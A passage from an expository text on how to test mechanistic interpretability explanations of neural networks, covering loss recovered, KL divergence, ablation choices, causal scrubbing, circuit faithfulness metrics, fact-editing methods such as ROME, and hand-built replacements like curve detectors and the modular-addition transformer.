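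Paulo and Belrose's phrase "behavior and performance" covers two requirements. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" on two prompts, and gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second. A rewritten model gives it 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Both models have an average loss of about 0.92, so their performance is identical, but they choose opposite words on both prompts.

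A measure called KL divergence detects this. If the original model gives each possible next word $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the rewritten model gives it $q(w)$, the divergence is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two models make the same predictions, and it is about 0.83 on each prompt in this example. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured both loss and KL divergence when they substituted reconstructed activations into language models. KL divergence seems the better choice for testing whether someone has explained a particular network, since a replacement shouldn't get credit for being right where the original was wrong.

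That leaves the tolerance. Bushnaq says "roughly as good", and Paulo and Belrose speak of preserving performance, but neither version comes with a number.

### How much counts as a large part

There are at least four ways to measure how much of a model someone has rewritten, and they can give very different answers.

The simplest way to measure how much of a model a researcher has rewritten is to count parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. One of its MLP layers has about 4.7 million, which is under 4% of the total, while the table of token vectors has about 31%. A researcher who rewrote one MLP layer could therefore say that they had rewritten one of the model's 12 MLP layers or less than 4% of its parameters.

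Counting parameters also treats them as equally important, though some clearly matter more than others. Counting only the large ones doesn't fix this. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, measured how connections inside a trained transformer affect its training loss. It found helpful and harmful connections of every size, so someone who reads only the large weights can miss important circuits.

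The interpretability company Goodfire (2026) has a method for splitting a language model's parameters into subcomponents that each carry out a small part of what the model has learned. If the method finds the right subcomponents, rewriting 40% of them would be a more meaningful result than rewriting 40% of the raw weights.

Counting layers is convenient because they are easy to remove and replace, but they aren't equally important. Counting computation, such as multiplications per token, gives a different result. An attention layer compares each token with the earlier ones, so its share of the computation grows with the length of the text while its share of the parameters stays the same.

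The remaining option is to delete the part and see how much the loss rises. This comes closest to measuring what people want to know, how much of the model's performance they can account for. But the rises from deleting parts separately don't always sum to the rise from deleting them together. If two heads do the same job, deleting either one might raise the loss by only 0.01 because the other still does the job, while deleting both raises it by 1.0. A researcher who measured the heads one at a time would conclude that the pair hardly matters. To avoid this, the researcher has to delete all the rewritten parts together and report the total rise in loss. The share of parameters is still worth reporting too, because a small part can have a large effect on the loss.

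### Loss recovered and its compute equivalent

A rise in loss is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Researchers therefore often report loss recovered, the share of the damage from deleting a part that its replacement undoes. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the procedure, it takes three runs on the same data: one with the original activations, one with the replacement, and one with the activations set to zero. The score is

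$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deletion}} - L_{\text{rewrite}}}{L_{\text{deletion}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, deletion raises it to 10.0, and the rewritten model has a loss of 3.2. The score is then

$$\frac{10.0 - 3.2}{10.0 - 3.0} = \frac{6.8}{7.0} \approx 97\%.$$

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a replacement scores 0% if it always outputs zeros and 100% if it reproduces the activations perfectly. The score is negative if the replacement does more harm than leaving the part out.

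The 97% score depends heavily on how much the deletion raised the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that setting the residual stream to zero causes a very high loss, so even a replacement that explains the behaviour very poorly can score well. If the researcher in the example above had used mean ablation instead, and this had raised the loss only to 3.4, the same replacement, with the same loss of 3.2, would have scored $(3.4 - 3.2)/(3.4 - 3.0) = 50\%$.

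Gao and colleagues prefer to ask how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss as the altered one. Loss falls slowly as training compute $C$ grows, roughly as a power law. For illustration, take

$$L = kC^{-0.05},$$

where $k$ is a constant. Dividing the equation for the rewritten model by the one for the original removes $k$, and solving for compute gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{rewrite}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{3.2}{3.0}\right)^{-1/0.05} = \left(\frac{3.2}{3.0}\right)^{-20} \approx 0.28.$$

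The rewritten model is as good as one trained on about 28% of the compute.

| Measure of the same rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0.2 |
| Loss recovered, with zero ablation (loss 10.0) | 97% |
| Loss recovered, with mean ablation (loss 3.4) | 50% |
| Equivalent training compute | about 28% |

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then replaced those activations with its reconstructions. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

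The two figures differ so much because most of the fall in loss happens early in training, when a model learns common words and basic grammar. Later improvements in loss are small but take most of the compute, and many of the abilities people value probably come with them. A replacement that loses only those later improvements still gets a high score for loss recovered.

The compute equivalent is sensitive to the exponent. With 0.1 instead of 0.05, the answer in the example would be 52%. Paulo and Belrose avoid choosing an exponent by comparing their altered model with copies of the model saved earlier in training. On their test prompts, however, the loss of these copies didn't fall steadily, so they could only give approximate figures. A rewritten model with the same loss as a smaller one also doesn't necessarily have the same abilities. The smaller model may be slightly worse at everything,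 while the rewritten one may be excellent at most things and very bad at whatever the erased part did.

Neither figure measures understanding by itself. Most published scores are for sparse autoencoders, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for them, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. The formula uses three losses, and none depends on whether the replacement came from an explanation or from more training.

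### Why a trained copy doesn't pass

A researcher can easily get a high score without understanding how the part works. They can record the part's inputs and outputs for millions of tokens, train a new network to reproduce the outputs, and put it in the part's place. With enough data and a large enough network, the loss will hardly change.

The researcher has skipped the second step of the test, because they never produced an explanation. They have only another set of weights that an optimiser found, which may be just as unreadable as the first. Doubling the training data will probably improve the copy and raise the loss recovered, but nobody will know any more about how the part works. The result shows only that a network can learn the part's behaviour from examples.

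A trained copy can still be useful if it is easier to read than the original. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a network with sparse features, trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers then trace how the features affect each other on a particular prompt. The transcoders only imitate the MLP layers, so any understanding comes afterwards, when people work out what the features stand for and how they interact.

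Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder to imitate a layer, and then, in a separate stage, replaced the activations of its features with predictions from written explanations. Only the second stage tests the explanations. Replacing the layer with the transcoder also raises the loss, so a fair report should give the loss after each stage. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the imitation or the explanations caused the increase.

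The line between rewriting and imitation isn't perfectly sharp. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a neuron's activation rises linearly with sentence length, and the researcher estimates the slope from recorded activations. That seems harmless, since the explanation specifies nearly everything and only one number comes from the data. If a million numbers come from the data, the explanation contributes little. Researchers can report how many values they fitted so that readers can judge this. They can also repeat the test with each feature given another feature's explanation. If the model does equally well, the explanations contributed nothing.

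Reading a trained copy is also risky because the copy may get the right outputs in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial model that computes with true-or-false values and whose real circuit the researchers knew. The transcoders could turn a circuit with several successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits. The resulting explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. An artificial model can't show how often this happens in real language models.

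### Equal outputs from different steps

Even a replacement that a person writes by hand, with no training at all, can match the outputs and be wrong about the mechanism. The absolute value function $|x|$, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, is enough to show this. Here are two networks that compute it:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad B(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x.$$

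Network A has one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and adds their activations. Network B doubles the activation of a single neuron and subtracts the input through a direct connection. For $x = 3$, A computes $3 + 0$ and B computes $6 - 3$. For $x = -3$, both compute $0 + 3$. Their outputs agree for every input.

Suppose a researcher studies A and wrongly concludes that it doubles positive inputs and then subtracts the input. They erase A and write B's formula in its place. The loss doesn't change, so loss recovered and compute equivalent are both 100%. The rewrite passes even with zero tolerance, but the account of A's internal steps is false, because nothing in A holds the value 6 when the input is 3.

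Deleting a term inside A reveals the mistake if the researcher picks the right input. The table shows the output after each deletion. The columns for B show what the researcher's account predicts.

| Deletion | A at $x=3$ | B at $x=3$ | A at $x=-3$ | B at $x=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First term | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second term | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If A worked like B, deleting its second term would raise the output at $x = 3$ from 3 to 6. But the second term of A is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is zero for positive inputs, so the output stays at 3. For negative inputs, deleting either term gives the same output in A as in B, so a researcher who tested only negative inputs would not notice the error.

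B's formula is a realistic alternative. The transcoders that Paulo and Belrose trained have a direct linear connection from input to output in addition to their sparse features, so they could represent $|x|$ in exactly this way. Training that rewards sparsity could even favour B's formula, because its neuron is active only for positive inputs, while A has one active neuron for every nonzero input.

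Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used the absolute value function to study how training can produce such mismatches. The original layer applied network A's formula separately to each number in a list. Transcoders trained on random lists recovered the two neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detected this list and produced the entire correct output for it. The original layer has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because training favours sparsity, and the shortcut uses one active feature instead of three.

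A simple version of this feature shows how to detect it. Suppose the feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and it adds that value to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated list, the activation is 1 and the feature gives the correct outputs, $(1, 1, 1)$. If $x_2$ drops to 0.9, the original layer returns $(1, 0.9, 1)$, but the feature alone returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

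Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the transcoder during training for any difference between how its outputs and the original's respond to small changes in each input. This got rid of the memorising feature, although some of the other features still didn't exactly match the ideal ones. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition probably blurs these responses. He also notes that a transcoder can't stray arbitrarily far from the original, because it replaces only one layer at a time and has to reproduce the correct values after each one. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. A rewrite isn't constrained in this way if it replaces many layers at once and researchers check only the final output.

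## Deleting and editing parts of a model

To rewrite part of a network, a researcher needs an explanation detailed enough to replace that part. Two weaker tests are much more common. One is to delete the parts that supposedly don't matter for a task and check that the model still does the task. The other is to edit the weights where a piece of information is supposedly stored and check that the model's answers change as expected.

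### What takes the place of a deleted part

Deleting part of a model means choosing what to put in place of its output, because later layers always receive some number from earlier ones. Suppose an attention head writes 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 12 when it is plural, and a researcher deletes the head while the model processes a sentence with a singular subject.

- Zero ablation gives the later layers 0, far below either normal value.
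- Mean ablation gives them 11 if both kinds of sentence are equally common. This carries no information about the subject.
- Resampling ablation copies the head's output from a randomly chosen sentence. Half the time this is 12, a false signal that the subject is plural.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. Researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that its output has no information relevant to the task, not that later layers ignore it. Resampling keeps the part's output within its normal range of values and only breaks its connection to the current input.

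Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It removes information about the input, but it can also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from the missing information measures how important the part was. Li and Janson therefore use whichever constant does the least damage:

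$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the part's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Gradient descent is used to find $a^*$. In GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names, this "optimal ablation" of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. A constant carries no information about the input, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

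Activation patching uses the same operation on a matched pair of prompts, such as "the parents" and "the parent". The researcher runs the model on both and copies one activation from one run into the other. If copying the singular activation into the plural run changes "are" to "is", the original activation was needed for "are". Copying the plural activation into the singular run tests whether it is enough to produce "are".

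### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known application of the deletion test is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

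A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends along chosen routes without changing its other effects. Three Name Mover Heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. S-Inhibition Heads make the Name Mover Heads attend less to the repeated name, using information from other heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds.

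Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all the other heads. They averaged over sentences that used the same templates but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The averages therefore kept the grammar but not which name was repeated. The researchers judged the circuit by three criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone do the task as well as the full model? | It kept 87% of the logit difference |
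| Completeness | Do the circuit and the full model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both? | They differed by up to 3.09, out of an original 3.56 |
| Minimality | Does every head in the circuit matter, at least once certain others are gone? | Each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value |

Completeness is there to catch redundancy. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, each able to do the task alone. An explanation that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful. If a researcher deletes that circuit, however, the explanation predicts failure, and the model carries on with the other one. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, with $F$ as the average logit difference, the incompleteness after removing a set of heads $K$ is

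$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

The incompleteness score was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind. It reached 3.09 only when they searched for the most damaging sets, which usually mixed heads of several kinds and had no obvious interpretation.

A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven kinds of head came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, even though it was the less complete account.

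The 26 heads also depend on the MLP layers, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

The most persuasive evidence for the circuit may be a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name too should make it prefer the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeated the correct name, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

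### Causal scrubbing

The criteria above test which heads are in a circuit, but not what each one does. Causal scrubbing tests both. The researcher states a hypothesis about what each part computes, then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should leave the model's behavior unchanged if the hypothesis is correct.

For example, a small network might receive three numbers and have to report whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant.

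1. Choose a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes".
2. D's output should depend only on the combined answer, so choose another input for which that is also "yes", such as (8, 0, 4), and use it to determine what D receives.
3. For A, choose an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number being greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, choose one that agrees that the second number is not, such as (2, 3, 6).
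4. Take everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant from random inputs. This includes C's output and any influence of the third number on A or B.
5. Calculate the network's output from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for the reference input.

After many rounds, the researcher compares the average loss with the original network's. If the hypothesis is right, they should be about the same.

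Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer trained to recognise whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They thought that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They also proposed how the heads do this. They scored their hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The score was 88% when the hypothesis specified how the first two heads work, 84% when it specified how the third works, and 72% when it specified both.

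They also tested the simple account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a model with two attention layers. On text where induction was likely to help, the account recovered 35% of the performance. A revised account recovered 86%. It let the heads match three tokens instead of one and take in more information from the first layer, and it treated three first-layer heads as special cases.

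The improvement is real, but each change also let more information through. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps and scores 100%, so a score means little unless readers know how specific the hypothesis was.

A hypothesis can also get a high score despite mistakes. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If a hypothesis leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, deleting those parts can improve performance and make up for something else the hypothesis misses. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add the details to a hypothesis that would change its score most.

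Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later commented that he didn't really know what scores such as 20% or 50% meant. He still considered the method the most reasonable way to measure how much someone has explained, but he came to doubt that faithful explanations of non-toy models were feasible and wished he had never worked on producing them. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, and that an existing account of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up.

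### How the choice of deletion changes the score

The 87% score for the name circuit is less reliable than it seems, because it depends on how the experiment was done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a score, including what value replaces a deleted part, whether to delete whole heads or single connections between them, and whether to do so at every token. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

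When they varied these choices for the name circuit, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Deleting connections instead of heads raised the score, while using resampled values instead of averages lowered it. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%. A circuit that scores above 100% prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so it does not faithfully reproduce the model's behavior.

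The score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent and wide variation among the ordinary ones. The average therefore doesn't show that the circuit behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

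Other circuits have even stranger scores. A score of 1 would mean that a circuit matches the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a study of how models handle sentences with a misleading beginning, reports scores of 3.48 and 0.07 for circuits from 2024.

Miller and colleagues think no deletion method is always right, because the method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply that information itself. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. They demonstrated the problem with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of the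 same length. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Li and Janson's results give some support to the hand-made name circuit. With mean ablation, resampling or matched prompts, an automatic search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-made one and deviated 84–85% less from the full model. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size deviated only 29% less. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from spoofing. But optimal ablation fits a constant to every deleted component, so a good score partly reflects how well the researcher tuned those constants.

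### Parts that compensate for a deletion

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, compensated for the loss. They suspected this was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout.

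*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when heads were resampled one at a time, other components made up for part of the loss from many heads in later layers. Some of this apparent repair may not require other components to take over. Two heads in GPT-2 small normally lower the score of the name that the Name Mover Heads raise, and they lower it less once the Name Mover Heads are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the name task to these two heads.

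Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that most compensation works like this. Instead of deleting a signal outright, they varied its strength $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the model's answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

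For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in normal operation and +1 after deletion. It follows the same rule in both states, although someone who compared only those two contributions would think it had changed its behavior to restore the answer. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. Seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in the name circuit were also counterweights. However, the researchers had selected the components for their connection with words such as "true" and "false", and the linear relationship held only within the signal's normal range.

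Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, take the more usual view that some backups are dormant until needed. They look for heads whose deletion does more damage once the main heads are gone. For example, if removing a head changes the output by 0.01 in the intact model but by 0.5 after the Name Mover Heads are gone, it is probably a backup. Their method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

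Whichever view is right, the compensation is large. Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Mover Heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Benchmarks for circuits

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed tasks, prompts and replacement inputs. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and its largest model has eight billion parameters. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. The other tests how well they find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition.

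In the circuit track, a circuit's score $f$ works like loss recovered, but with logit differences instead of losses. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than the network with everything ablated, and 1 if it matches the full network. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results into two measures. The first rewards high values of $f$, and the second penalises any distance from 1. A circuit that scores 1.2 because it omits heads that reduce the logit difference therefore does better on the first measure than a circuit that scores 1, but worse on the second. The second measure is more relevant to whether someone has explained what the model does.

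In the original results, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or trained a mask that switches connections off. In the other track, the best method used labelled examples to search for the quantity in question, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

The BlackboxNLP workshop turned the benchmark into a shared task later in 2025. Three teams improved on the circuit results, partly by combining existing methods. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, and proposed their own framework with five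 dimensions.

These benchmarks show that methods for locating important parts are improving. But a list of connections isn't yet an explanation, because a method can do very well in MIB's circuit track without anyone knowing what any of those connections contributes.

### Locating and changing a stored fact

The editing test became prominent with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes a single fact in a language model, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

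Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model stores the fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran the model on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower", which made "Paris" much less likely. Finally, they restored individual activations from the first run to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Restoring the activations of MLP layers in the middle of the network had a large effect at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve the fact and that later attention layers carry it to the end of the prompt.

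This map also depends on the method of deletion. Li and Janson repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, but replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the final token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W_2$, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k^*$ is the layer's vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The method uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix so that the key returns it:

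$$\hat{W} = W_2 + \frac{(v^* - W_2k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and reduces the edit's effect on them. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$.

Here is a case with two dimensions. Let $W_2$ return every key unchanged, let $C$ be the identity matrix, and suppose the key (1, 0) should now return (0, 1). The formula gives

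$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the edited one, still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the edited one and now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). An edit can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

A follow-up method, MEMIT, changes many facts at once. It computes how the residual stream would have to change for each fact, then spreads that change across several consecutive MLP layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sharma and colleagues used it to insert up to 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

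### Whether the location matters

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the model stores it. For each fact, the study compared the tracing effect at different layers of GPT-J with how well an edit at each layer worked, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but some layers were better for editing in general, whatever tracing had found for the fact. The study also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Even in the most favourable case, the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the layer alone.

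Both results can be right because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to bring back the old answer. An edit introduces a new answer, and since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough change at any of many places could override whatever the model retrieves elsewhere. Successful edits are therefore weak evidence for the location that tracing identified.

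Wang and Veitch make this point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They studied an earlier claim that certain attention heads encode truthfulness, which rested partly on the finding that changing those heads' activations makes a model's answers more truthful. They used optimisation to find the best change at a given set of heads. The best changes at randomly chosen heads worked as well as those at the selected heads, and could match training the whole model. Testing only the selected heads would have seemed to confirm the claim.

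### Effects on related facts

If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For example, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, the model's answer about that person's siblings may have to change too. The editing methods often failed to produce these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing the weights, worked better overall. These results suggest that the edits mostly change the model's answer to one kind of question, rather than a stored record that it uses to answer all related questions.

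More recent work casts doubt on the direct answers too. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that single edits succeeded about 97% of the time under the usual tests but 38.5% of the time under realistic ones. Earlier tests often fed the model the correct answer token by token while checking its output, which revealed the answer's content and length. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed drastically by 1,000 edits.

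*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each edit to directions that leave a sample of existing keys unaffected. In the example above, this would protect a key like (0.6, 0.8) if the sample included it. The restriction makes a long series of edits less destructive, but it doesn't require a better account of how the model uses the facts.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models edit themselves to repair damage rather than change facts. A model with 27 billion parameters had to repair a damaged copy of itself whose answers often ran on to the length limit. It compared internal activations on answers that finished with those on answers that didn't, and edited the copy along the direction between them. The repaired copy again gave correct answers to problems that the model hadn't used for the repair. The model could have done this without understanding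 what the damaged weights had computed.

### What a successful edit is evidence of

Fine-tuning shows that someone can change a model's behaviour without understanding the model. They can continue training it on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" until it gives that answer, and they don't need to know anything about layers or keys. ROME uses the same kind of optimisation to find $v^*$, so we would expect the edited model to say "Rome".

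ROME's precision is better evidence. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer produced the new fact every time and carried it over to about 88% of paraphrases. But the model then preferred the correct answer on only about 40% of questions about similar subjects, down from 78% before the edit. With ROME, the figures were about 96% for paraphrases and 75% for similar subjects. Treating the layer as a memory with keys therefore seems to capture something real about how it works. But the layer may not be where the model normally keeps the fact, since Hase and colleagues found that equally good edits were possible elsewhere.

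A successful edit isn't necessary for understanding either. Someone could know what the three Name Mover Heads do and still barely affect the model's answer by changing them, because the backup heads compensate. Someone could also know which weights hold a fact but be unable to change it without altering others, because superposition stores many facts in the same weights. In both cases, someone with a good explanation would predict that the edit fails.

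Testing whether an explanation predicts the results of edits is therefore more informative than testing whether one edit succeeds. A researcher who claims to know how GPT-J stores the Eiffel Tower's location could list, before editing the model, which related answers will change, which won't, and which other layers could be edited equally well. They could then compare these predictions with the results of the edit, of fine-tuning, and of edits at random layers.

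## Small networks replaced by equations, hand-set weights or programs

Editing or deleting parts of a network leaves most of it as training made it. In a few cases, researchers have gone further, using an explanation to derive equations, hand-set weights or a program that replaces the whole network or a part that has a recognisable job.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

The earliest of these cases comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the wheel and car neurons. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors from earlier neurons that respond to lines and edges. An arc is roughly a chain of short lines, each at a slightly different angle from the last, so a neuron can detect an arc by adding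 up the outputs of line detectors whose angles and positions match it.

Chris Olah then built an artificial version, which Nick Cammarata expanded. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers based on the explanation, without copying the trained values. The artificial neurons responded much like the real ones to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations.

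These weights were set by hand, not by an optimiser, so the match can't be the result of training a copy. But clean synthetic curves are an easy test, and the artificial detectors performed poorly on the colours and textures of real photographs. The comparison also measures only how the neurons respond, not how well InceptionV1 would classify images with the artificial neurons in place.

### Addition on a circle

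The best-known case with a measurement of performance is a small transformer that does modular addition. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, adds them and returns the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised the training pairs early but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

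Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. It does this several times in parallel, each time with a different spacing between neighbouring numbers. The spacing is the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has four steps.

1. The embedding, which looks up a vector for each token, converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$.
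2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output matrices multiply the cosine from step 2 by $\cos(w_kc)$ and the sine by $\sin(w_kc)$. The sum of the two products is the candidate's score, and by another trigonometric identity it equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

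4. The network adds up the scores for all the frequencies it uses.

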